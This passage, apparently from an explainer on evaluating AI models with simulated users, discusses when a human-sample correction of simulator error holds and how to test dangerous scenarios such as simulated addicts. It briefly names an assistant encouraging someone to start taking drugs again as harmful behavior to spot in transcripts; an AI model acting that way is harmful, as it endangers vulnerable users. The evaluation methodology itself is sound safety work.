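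The correction is valid only if the people are a random sample of the population that the personas represent and nobody has adjusted the simulator to fit their answers. It also applies only to the assistants and topics in the human sample. In the example, the simulator's error was 1.8 points for one assistant and 0.1 for the other, so a correction estimated on last month's version could be badly wrong for this month's. Developers can still use simulation to narrow down a dozen versions, or to find the topics and users where problems seem most likely, and then recruit people for those.

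The most dangerous scenarios will have no human sample, because nobody can ethically recruit people with a drug problem to find out how far a simulated addict's answers differ from theirs. The tester can check the simulator on milder cases, such as advice about skipping the gym or spending too much, and see whether its errors grow as the stakes rise. If they do, the simulated ratings for the dangerous cases deserve little trust. The transcripts are still useful, because a reader can recognize harmful behavior, such as encouraging someone to start taking drugs again, without a belief rating.
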